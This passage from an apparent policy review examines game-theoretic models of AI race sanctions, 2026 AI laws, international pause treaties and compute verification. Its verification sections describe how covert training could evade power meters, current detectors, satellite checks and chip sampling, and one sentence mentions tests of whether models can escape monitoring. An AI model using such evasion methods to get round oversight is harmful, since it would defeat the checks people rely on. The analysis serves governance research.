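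Sanctions help only in the middle zone. As the previous section explained, taking away an unsafe player's earnings for a round has little effect in a short race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies a sanction on speed. Safe developers slow down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, but this also slows them down. If the sanction stops the unsafe developer completely, safe conduct has the advantage throughout the middle zone, even when the punisher loses just as much speed. In a race of 100 steps, a sanction that takes three quarters of the unsafe developer's speed, and the same amount from the punisher, lowers the zone's upper limit from 78 percent to about 56 percent.

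Below the lower limit, the same sanctions cause what the researchers call over-regulation. An effective sanction that takes little to impose suppresses corner-cutting even though it benefits developers more as a group. The researchers suggest rewarding safe developers when the risk is unknown, because rewards do not cause over-regulation in the model, and reserving punishment for technologies known to be dangerous.

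The weight this deserves depends on who would suffer in a disaster. The models measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues found similar results when a setback also harms other participants in the race, but the public is not a participant. If an accident could kill people with no stake in the race, conduct that is efficient for the developers may still be far too dangerous, and sanctions are justified over a larger zone than the table shows.

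Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a way to regulate without knowing the risk. Developers can promise each other to work safely, and only those who break the promise face sanctions, from the other party or from an institution. When the risk is low, developers decline to promise and carry on without penalty. In the middle zone, declining brings little advantage, because developers who are willing to promise also skip safety when their rival declines. Unsafe conduct therefore becomes rarer where it is harmful but persists where it benefits the group.

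This design is reasonable for companies that worry mainly about one another. It is less suitable for a moratorium, because a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated can refuse to join and remain free to build.

#### Later models and tests

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies at different stages of development that invest in both performance and safety, with regulation setting a minimum level of safety. In this model, a low minimum can reduce overall safety below what it would be without regulation. A well-chosen minimum can leave all the companies better off, because each can rely on the others to meet it, and they would choose it if asked. The gains are largest when the rules cover the whole chain of development instead of a single company.

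Evidence so far gives little support to these models' predictions about when players switch strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han report that a simplified evolutionary model reproduces the general pattern of play in their experiment. In that model, unsafe strategies are stable when the maximum risk of a setback is 10 or 60 percent, but only a conditionally safe strategy is stable at 90 percent. Yet their participants played no more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent.

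*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares evolutionary predictions with the choices of language models. The theory predicted unsafe play 99.2 percent of the time at low risk, 98.0 percent at medium risk and 1.9 percent at high risk. In a pilot with a Qwen model and a story about technology, the model never played unsafe at any risk level. Other stories with identical rules produced unsafe play up to about a third of the time. According to the study, these results do not refute the theory, because it concerns populations that change over time. Still, a regulator should not expect a sanction just above a calculated threshold to change behaviour abruptly.

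Most of these models also assume that the winner takes everything, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out. If several AI systems can share the market, a company loses less by coming second, and a smaller sanction should be enough to keep it from cutting corners.

### What the law threatens in late 2026

Existing penalties are small compared with what AI companies stand to gain, and they mostly concern safety procedures and disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish required documents, make false statements about risks or depart from their own safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is about a millionth of the valuation at which Anthropic reportedly filed to go public. New York's RAISE Act, signed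 in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from January 2027. California also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but does not offer them the kind of reward that seems to have worked against fraud.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can end the company's European sales, but it does not stop the company from training a more capable model in another country.

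In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to federal testing before deployment, and violators would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill's main prohibition is on deployment, so a company could still train a system before submitting it.

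None of these measures makes it an offence simply to train a more capable model. A legislature could create that offence, require a licence for large training runs, and authorise courts to close unlicensed projects and punish executives who defied a closure order. The low penalties of late 2026 reflect what legislatures have chosen to prohibit, and are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a law that put its project, its investors' money and its executives' freedom at risk.

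## Enforcement between states, with no authority above them

No court can close data centres run by the United States or China as it could a company's, so an agreement between the two countries has to be self-enforcing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies to AI a test that the economist Scott Barrett (2003) set for environmental treaties, which requires both participation and compliance to be self-enforcing. Each country must be better off inside the agreement than without it, after paying for the inspections, and no country may gain by cheating while the others comply. These requirements are in tension because more inspection makes cheating less attractive but the agreement more expensive to join.

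### The objection that the game ends

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a player after the last round, so both cheat in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore earns no reward, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A single successful breakout to superintelligence might put a country beyond its rivals' reach, leaving no later round in which they could punish it. This is why *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes a contest that continues indefinitely its first condition for a pause.

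This is a good objection to punishment that comes after a breakout has succeeded. But a breakout takes time, and a rival that discovers it early enough can punish it before it succeeds, without needing a later round.

### Why a 32 percent chance of detection can deter

Gan's model begins with two countries that have paused their work on more capable AI but continue safety research. One is six months behind the other. Each decides, once, whether to keep to the pause or secretly advance. A country that advances can't change course, and a rival that finds out too late can do nothing about it, so the model accepts the premise that a successful breakout ends the game. One country's payoffs are:

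| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting while the rival advances) |
| Advance | 3.2 (unanswered breakout) | 1.0 (contested race) |

Gan builds these figures from a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for sole control of the outcome. The countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out by advancing while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that breaks out therefore gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

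Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing pays 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if it doesn't. Now let q be the chance that the rival discovers a breakout in time to answer it by restarting its own programme. A country that cheats then gets 1.0 with probability q and 3.2 otherwise, so complying is at least as good when

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q

which gives q ≥ 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. The required chance is so low because a cheat gains only 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 by getting caught. The threat is also credible. Once a country has discovered the breakout, restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so it would carry out the threat for its own benefit.

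Above 32 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt, so the countries need some confidence in each other as well as inspectors.

With Gan's risks, the required chance of detection rises with the value of sole control but never passes 70 percent. If sole control is worth 40 instead of 4, the threshold rises to about 66 percent. In the earlier example with a prize of a million, inspectors had to be almost infallible because pausing was worth nothing. In Gan's model, a country that pauses keeps its claim to half the control, so the 70 percent limit would not apply to a permanent ban under which nobody ever gets the prize.

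The threshold is the level of monitoring that should deter a breakout, but a government might try one anyway, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, and it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan uses, that would cost each country about 5.2, while cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. Even if both countries spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. An agreement on these terms is therefore safe only while neither government wants to try a breakout.

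### How long such an agreement lasts

The chance of timely detection depends on the length of the response window. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If inspectors had about a 3 percent chance of finding a secret project each month, their total chance of finding it within those 12 months would reach the 32 percent threshold.

Meanwhile both countries keep adding chips. In the example their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later runs faster, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors then have to work harder to find a project in time, and once the window is shorter than about 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. The table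 shows how long cooperation lasts in the main example and when Gan changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting a paused programme takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |
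| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

The limit in the second row comes from the model's range. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and a breakout started after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended.

Cooperation is hardest to sustain between near-equal rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with this follower possible. If the two countries are also equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, and no amount of monitoring helps if being ahead is enough to win. If winning requires a 12-month lead, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead is enough, cooperation never starts.

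The United States and China may not be near-equals in this sense. Parrack estimated that the United States had about nine times as much computing power as China. At that ratio, Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader's research implies that a lag of about three months would be enough for an agreement to start. An agreement could become harder to reach if China narrowed the gap in computing power.

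All these inputs are illustrative, and the dates are sensitive to them. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The payoffs are based on much less danger than the scenario used in the rest of the model, where racing from the start of the pause brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of danger the leader would rather wait than rejoin the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible until month 6.1, when safety research has made racing less deadly. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, cooperating is worth so little that the agreement lasts barely more than a day.

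Gan may also overstate the appeal of a breakout by assuming that a country has lost its position once its rival overtakes it. In the scenario, a follower that cheats throughout the pause still finishes second, because the leader restarts on schedule and overtakes it again. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

A penalty can deter a state even if success would end the game. Arguments that AI development cannot be stopped because there would be no later round in which to punish the winner must therefore also show that detection would come too late or that the response would fail.

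### Resuming the race

The simplest response to cheating is to resume racing, which a country can do without anyone's permission and without attacking anyone. It is also the response that fear undermines most, because the more dangerous a government believes the race to be, the less reason it has to rejoin it. A rival that knows this can cheat with more confidence. Most countries could not make this threat at all, because they have no AI programme of their own.

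Resuming the race involves no violence, but it brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, possibly in a worse form. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that chips and unused software techniques pile up during a slowdown. A race that resumed after several years could be much faster than the one the countries had stopped. This would hardly matter if the original risk of extinction was 99 percent, but it could make things much worse if that risk was 10 percent.

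### Trade and supply measures

Governments impose sanctions and export controls often enough to make the threat believable, and these measures are less likely than an attack to start a war. AI also depends on an unusually narrow supply chain. According to the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

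Cutting off new chips does little in the short run against a country that already has enough for its secret project, and sanctions may take years to hurt. Gan's calculations suggest that supply measures work better when imposed in advance, because they lengthen the time available to respond. If the leading country slows its rival's own research by a quarter, the rival takes 13.5 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the rate at which the leading country's ideas leak to the rival raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Gan doesn't model the cost of either measure.

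A determined government may also endure sanctions rather than comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

### Sabotage and strikes

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a more forceful regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would disable a threatening project by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible, and by bombing data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this already exists, because large training runs need conspicuous facilities that rivals can attack. They want to make it more stable by having states announce which acts would provoke which attacks, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals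 see what happens inside them.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that states would believe a threat to attack. Each would have to be confident that a rival took superintelligence seriously, would attack to prevent it, and would either succeed or escalate to total war. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and the threshold for superintelligence is much vaguer than the one for a bomb. A government might fail to notice that its rival was close, or prefer not to know.

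Under Gan's payoffs, a threat deters much less well when the violator doubts it. Suppose a strike would leave the violator with −5, far worse than the 1.0 it gets from a resumed race. If the violator is sure that discovery means a strike, a detection chance of about 9 percent is enough to deter it. If it thinks there is only a one in four chance that its rival will strike, and that the rival will otherwise do nothing, the required detection chance rises to 34 percent, slightly more than for the milder threat to resume the race. With the same one in four chance of a strike, but a rival that would otherwise resume the race, 19 percent is enough. A doubtful threat of force is therefore most useful when added to a response that the violator fully expects.

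Mowshowitz also shares the doubt in *The Jackpot Jinx* about sabotage that only delays a project, and is unsure that a few months would achieve much. A short delay may not achieve much by itself, but it could matter a great deal to a country that needs time to respond in another way. In Gan's example, needing two months to restart a paused programme makes cooperation end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Sabotage that stopped the violator's progress for those two months would restore the lost eight months of cooperation.

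Escalation is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz expects that missiles fired at many data centres would lead to full-scale war, though he notes that a successful strike doesn't automatically escalate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, partly because it makes both sides slow down, but they don't think it would halt AI progress permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable. The threat of force is therefore more credible while states still have limited options such as sabotage, and when the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

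### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft would prohibit the largest training runs and put large clusters of chips under supervision. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A country that suspects a violation notifies the other, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can order an inspection, and the inspected country must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

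Protective Actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Any member may take them on credible evidence that a state or another actor, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and under what conditions it would stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression.

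These deadlines are short compared with a response window of several months, so procedure need not use up much of it. The council is a weaker point because it needs consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids these vetoes with a council of 15 members that votes by majority. In both versions, though, the inspected country must approve the inspectors.

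MIRI's draft therefore relies on the two leading powers to police each other, using their own intelligence agencies and the right to take Protective Actions without prior approval. The council reviews each action afterwards, and the country that took it has a veto in that review too. Scher and colleagues state the threat openly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement. They also want it to restrain leaders who wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence and whom the danger alone would not deter. Publishing the threat partly answers Mowshowitz's worry about common knowledge, but it can't prove that a government would bomb a nuclear-armed rival. The strikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents hit Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

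A country may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it remains open to attack if it tries to build superintelligence. Many arms control treaties let a country begin a breakout lawfully by withdrawing, but a country that followed this treaty's withdrawal rules would leave with less capacity to build. A country could also break those rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that allowing chips to exist keeps breakout times short, and that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might stretch them to a decade or more. They chose to allow chips to preserve safe uses of AI.

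### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They reach a deal in 2029, allow some supervised progress, and pause from 2035 to 2040. The threat in Plan A, unlike the main one in MIRI's draft, is meant to destroy the means of cheating without attacking the rival's homeland.

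*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. Neither country can defend its data centres there against the other, but each can destroy its own before the other seizes them. If the deal collapses, both countries fall back on smaller reserves of chips, in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal. According to Forethought, American chips also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project presented the idea in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* as a way to reverse progress without starting a world war.

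If this worked, a violator would have roughly the chips it started with, which would remove much of the growth that shortens Gan's response window. But knowledge would still grow, and Forethought points out in the same essay that a violator could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using software techniques the deal had banned.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite seizure, sabotage or a first strike. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive an attack, whereas these data centres would be valuable assets that a country had to use or lose, and a false alarm could lead to their destruction. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations, although both are sovereign states with their own interests.

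Plan A has a reasonable answer to the risk of seizure: if the owner can reliably destroy the chips first, an attacker gains nothing by taking them. Placing the chips farther away would make a war over them more likely. But this answer doesn't address false alarms. Destroying the chips by mistake might kill nobody and still end the agreement, and both countries could then race again with their reserves. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal, because the plan describes the monitoring and the mutual threat in detail but has no procedures for making decisions.

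Plan A doesn't expect the threat to make the deal safe. One author estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, or about 7 percent a year if the risk is steady. Another estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. These are personal estimates. A review of the plan, *Plan A by AI 2040*, suggests that such a deal might become more stable with time, because AI could eventually help states enforce promises and detect lies. But those tools would be weakest at the start, when a rising power finds it hardest to persuade others that it will keep its word once it is stronger.

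## Verification: what inspectors could see and how soon

A threat to respond to a breakout works only if someone notices the breakout in time. In Gan's main example, inspectors needed about a 3 percent chance of finding a secret project each month. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that the real chance is close to zero, because secret AI research leaks almost no evidence. But a large AI project needs much more than research, and most of the rest is easier to find.

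### What leaves traces

As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make the more advanced chips, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public records and satellite images, accounts for only 15 percent of the chips.

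Data centres are conspicuous because of their cooling equipment and electricity use. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has no distinctive outward sign. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody is hiding are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 chips, but that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

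Training also produces records, such as logs and saved copies of the model, and requires staff who might disclose it. Algorithmic ideas leave much less evidence, because a researcher can test one on a handful of chips, too few for satellites or electricity meters to detect. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest tracking where key researchers work and monitoring their computers. They see no technological obstacle to the tracking, but think the monitoring would take significant effort. Both would be very intrusive, and neither would help against talented people whom inspectors had not identified.

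### Which methods exist

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses what states could verify now and after five years of serious effort. States can already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal. They can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but the researchers expect that they could after those five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify. These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly.

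The table combines these estimates with the readiness grades that Ansari and Barnett and colleagues give to individual methods.

| Method | What it checks | State in 2025–26 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in declared data centres | How many chips are there and whether they are running | No technological obstacle | Depends on access |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | In use, unreliable below about 10 megawatts | None |
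| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Anything that staff know | Available, effectiveness unclear | Little |
| Chip registry | Where new chips go | Needs engineering but no new science | No firm estimate |
| Timing of a chip's replies to distant servers | Whether the chip is where its owner says | Feasible soon in software | No firm estimate |
| Devices attached to cables and power supplies | Whether a site's activity matches its declared work | Early tests | Perhaps several months for simple devices |
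| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Whether the records are genuine | Early research | No firm estimate |
| Meters and locks built into chips | How much a chip computes and whether it follows set rules | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more for wide use |

Methods that need new chips are the slowest. If chip companies had started in December 2026, built-in meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which can prove what program a chip ran without revealing the data. Harack and colleagues think this could allow a rapid start. Ansari is more cautious, because the versions then available did not work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

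Another proposal is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor", a small chip that can prove what the AI chip has done or block what the rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states could trust such devices. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, with both sitting in the same case and the device locking if they disagreed. Inspectors would also oversee the factories and take apart one finished device in every 1,000. If somebody had compromised 1,000 devices, and examination always revealed it, the chance of catching at least one would be

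1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The chance that sampling finds at least one compromised device is above 99 percent when there are 5,000 of them, but below 10 percent when there are 100. Sampling is therefore good at preventing a large secret training run on compromised chips, but much worse at preventing theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device may be enough. Older chips without these devices would need their own registry.

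*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks: features inside the chips, devices on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Only the last three need little preparation. If each layer independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing a given violation, the three available now would together have a 66 percent chance, and all six would have an 88 percent chance. Real layers would be less independent, since a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues also warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

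### Whether forbidden research looks like permitted research

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* claims that forbidden AI research can pass for permitted research. How far this is true depends on whether inspectors are trying to verify a developer's intentions, the capabilities of its systems, or the inputs it uses.

Intentions are the hardest to verify, because the same experiment may be safety research in one laboratory and part of a breakout in another. A treaty that permitted or banned work according to its purpose would therefore be close to unverifiable, but a treaty can restrict what developers do, whatever their purpose. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines AI verification as independently attesting to matters such as how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it properly,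 and the definition does not mention intentions.

Capabilities can be tested, but no single measure captures them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for good results. Three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

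Loss can also change quickly without an equal change in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Radar Digital reports that capability measures showed no equivalent acceleration. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much they contribute to building their successors. Inspectors can apply those tests only if developers hand over their strongest models, so the tests can't reveal a model that inspectors don't know about.

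Inputs are easier to verify. If a treaty bans all large training runs, inspectors don't need to know what a run is for, but they do need to distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the electric current flowing into a chip is enough to tell the two apart. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training was hidden in short bursts among permitted work, the detector caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

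This is evidence against the claim that the two kinds of work look the same, but it comes from one chip running a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The detector can also miss hidden training, with no sign that anything is wrong, if the operator corrupts the original baseline recordings.

A simple electricity meter does much worse. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that in the worst case a power reading fails to rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the number format its operator declares. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. Measurements on real chips showed that an operator could hide at least 41 percent. If inspectors can also re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions,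 the worst-case figure falls to about 6 percent. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still equal almost 6,000 chips, so power readings would need support from other checks.

When inspectors cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work, a treaty can prohibit both. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires operators to switch chips off when current methods can't adequately verify how they are used, and has inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler rule, a halt to production of new AI chips, which rival states could check by watching the factories. Bans this broad could solve much of the verification problem, but states would have to give up useful AI services as well as dangerous research. Inspectors could still miss small experiments on hidden chips, which provide the strongest support for the claim that forbidden work is invisible.

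### False alarms

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few sites cheat. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, 2 percent of which are cheating, and their test catches 80 percent of cheats but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest sites:

| | Sites | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 20 | 16 |
| Honest | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 |

Of the 65 alarms, 16 are real, or about one in four. If only one site in 1,000 were cheating, fewer than one alarm in 60 would be real. If the test is repeated every month, with an independent 5 percent chance of error each time, an honest site has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

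The consequences for an agreement depend on what happens after an alarm. A government that bombed every flagged site would be wrong three times out of four. If it sent inspectors instead, and their visits had the same error rates but made mistakes independently, about 13 violating sites and two or three compliant ones would remain under suspicion, so about 84 percent of the remaining suspicions would be correct. However, the two stages together would catch only 64 percent of violators instead of 80. False alarms also help a violator whose site is flagged, because it can plausibly claim that the alarm is another mistake.

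In April 2026 Ansari found no published rate of false alarms for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's November experiment gave a first figure for detection from electric current, which was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a real training run would show up on many chips together, but nobody has yet shown how well this works in a full data centre.

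### Openness that exposes secrets

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), political scientists whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. A state wants to see enough of its rival's activity to be sure that the rival isn't cheating, but it may also learn what to copy, steal or attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot agree, even when both would be better off with the limits.

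AI data centres are hard to inspect without compromising security, because the same data centre may hold military plans, customers' data and models that could be copied in full. Gan's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not this loss of security. If the loss were as large as the spending on monitoring, and grew with it, the effect would be the same as doubling the cost of monitoring. In Gan's main example, that prevents an agreement from starting.

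The same conflict arises even without rivalry between states. Anthropic invited the evaluation group METR to assess how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence was missing. This works if readers trust METR, but the United States and China may have no inspector that both trust as much.

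Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. Harack and colleagues propose that a data centre produce a "commitment" for each piece of data it uses. Each commitment is a short string that fixes the data without revealing it. The operator would later bring the data to a neutral data centre that both states had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, check that the work had followed the rules, and report only the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record such evidence from a cluster's network traffic, as raw material for later compliance checks.

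States could make inspections less risky by keeping AI data centres away from military sites, and by delaying checks until the information is less sensitive. They could also jointly build simple monitoring devices using older chip technology, because these are easier to examine for hidden functions than an advanced chip. Nobody has built the neutral data centre, and Harack and colleagues list its design as a problem that still needs research. Stricter agreements need fewer of these measures, because an inspector can confirm that a chip is switched off or a factory is idle without learning anything about the models a country has built.

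### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Checks on computing power become less useful as developers learn to do more with less of it. In the December 2026 note on loss, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for this. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes the later stages of training and called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power.

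Some proposed limits on training compute already look too high. Koopmanschap and Barten found four detailed proposals that specify a limit. Two of them, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, require a licence above 10²⁵ operations but prohibit training only above 10²⁷, so most of the year's Claude models would have fallen below the prohibition. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the prohibition at 10²⁴, and the fourth proposal sets it at 10²⁵.

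Suppose an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a reasonable figure. A site with 10,000 of them, roughly the smallest that satellite images reliably reveal, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of three each year, 1,000 chips could do the job in the same time after about two years, and 100 could after about four, at sites nearly impossible to recognise from outside.

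The calculation holds capability fixed at the level of a 2026 model, which may be too low to matter. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and that the strongest probably used more computing. In Nesov's view, the relevant figure is the amount of computing that the more dangerous capabilities require. If a decisive system would take 10²⁸ operations with 2026 methods, the same threefold annual improvement would take about four years to reduce that to 10²⁶. A pause might also slow the improvement by preventing large experiments, though small ones would continue.

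Lowering the limit as algorithms improve would keep the rule relevant, but it would greatly increase the number of sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If tests wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant sites, each round would produce 50 false alarms among 1,000 such sites and 1,000 among 20,000.

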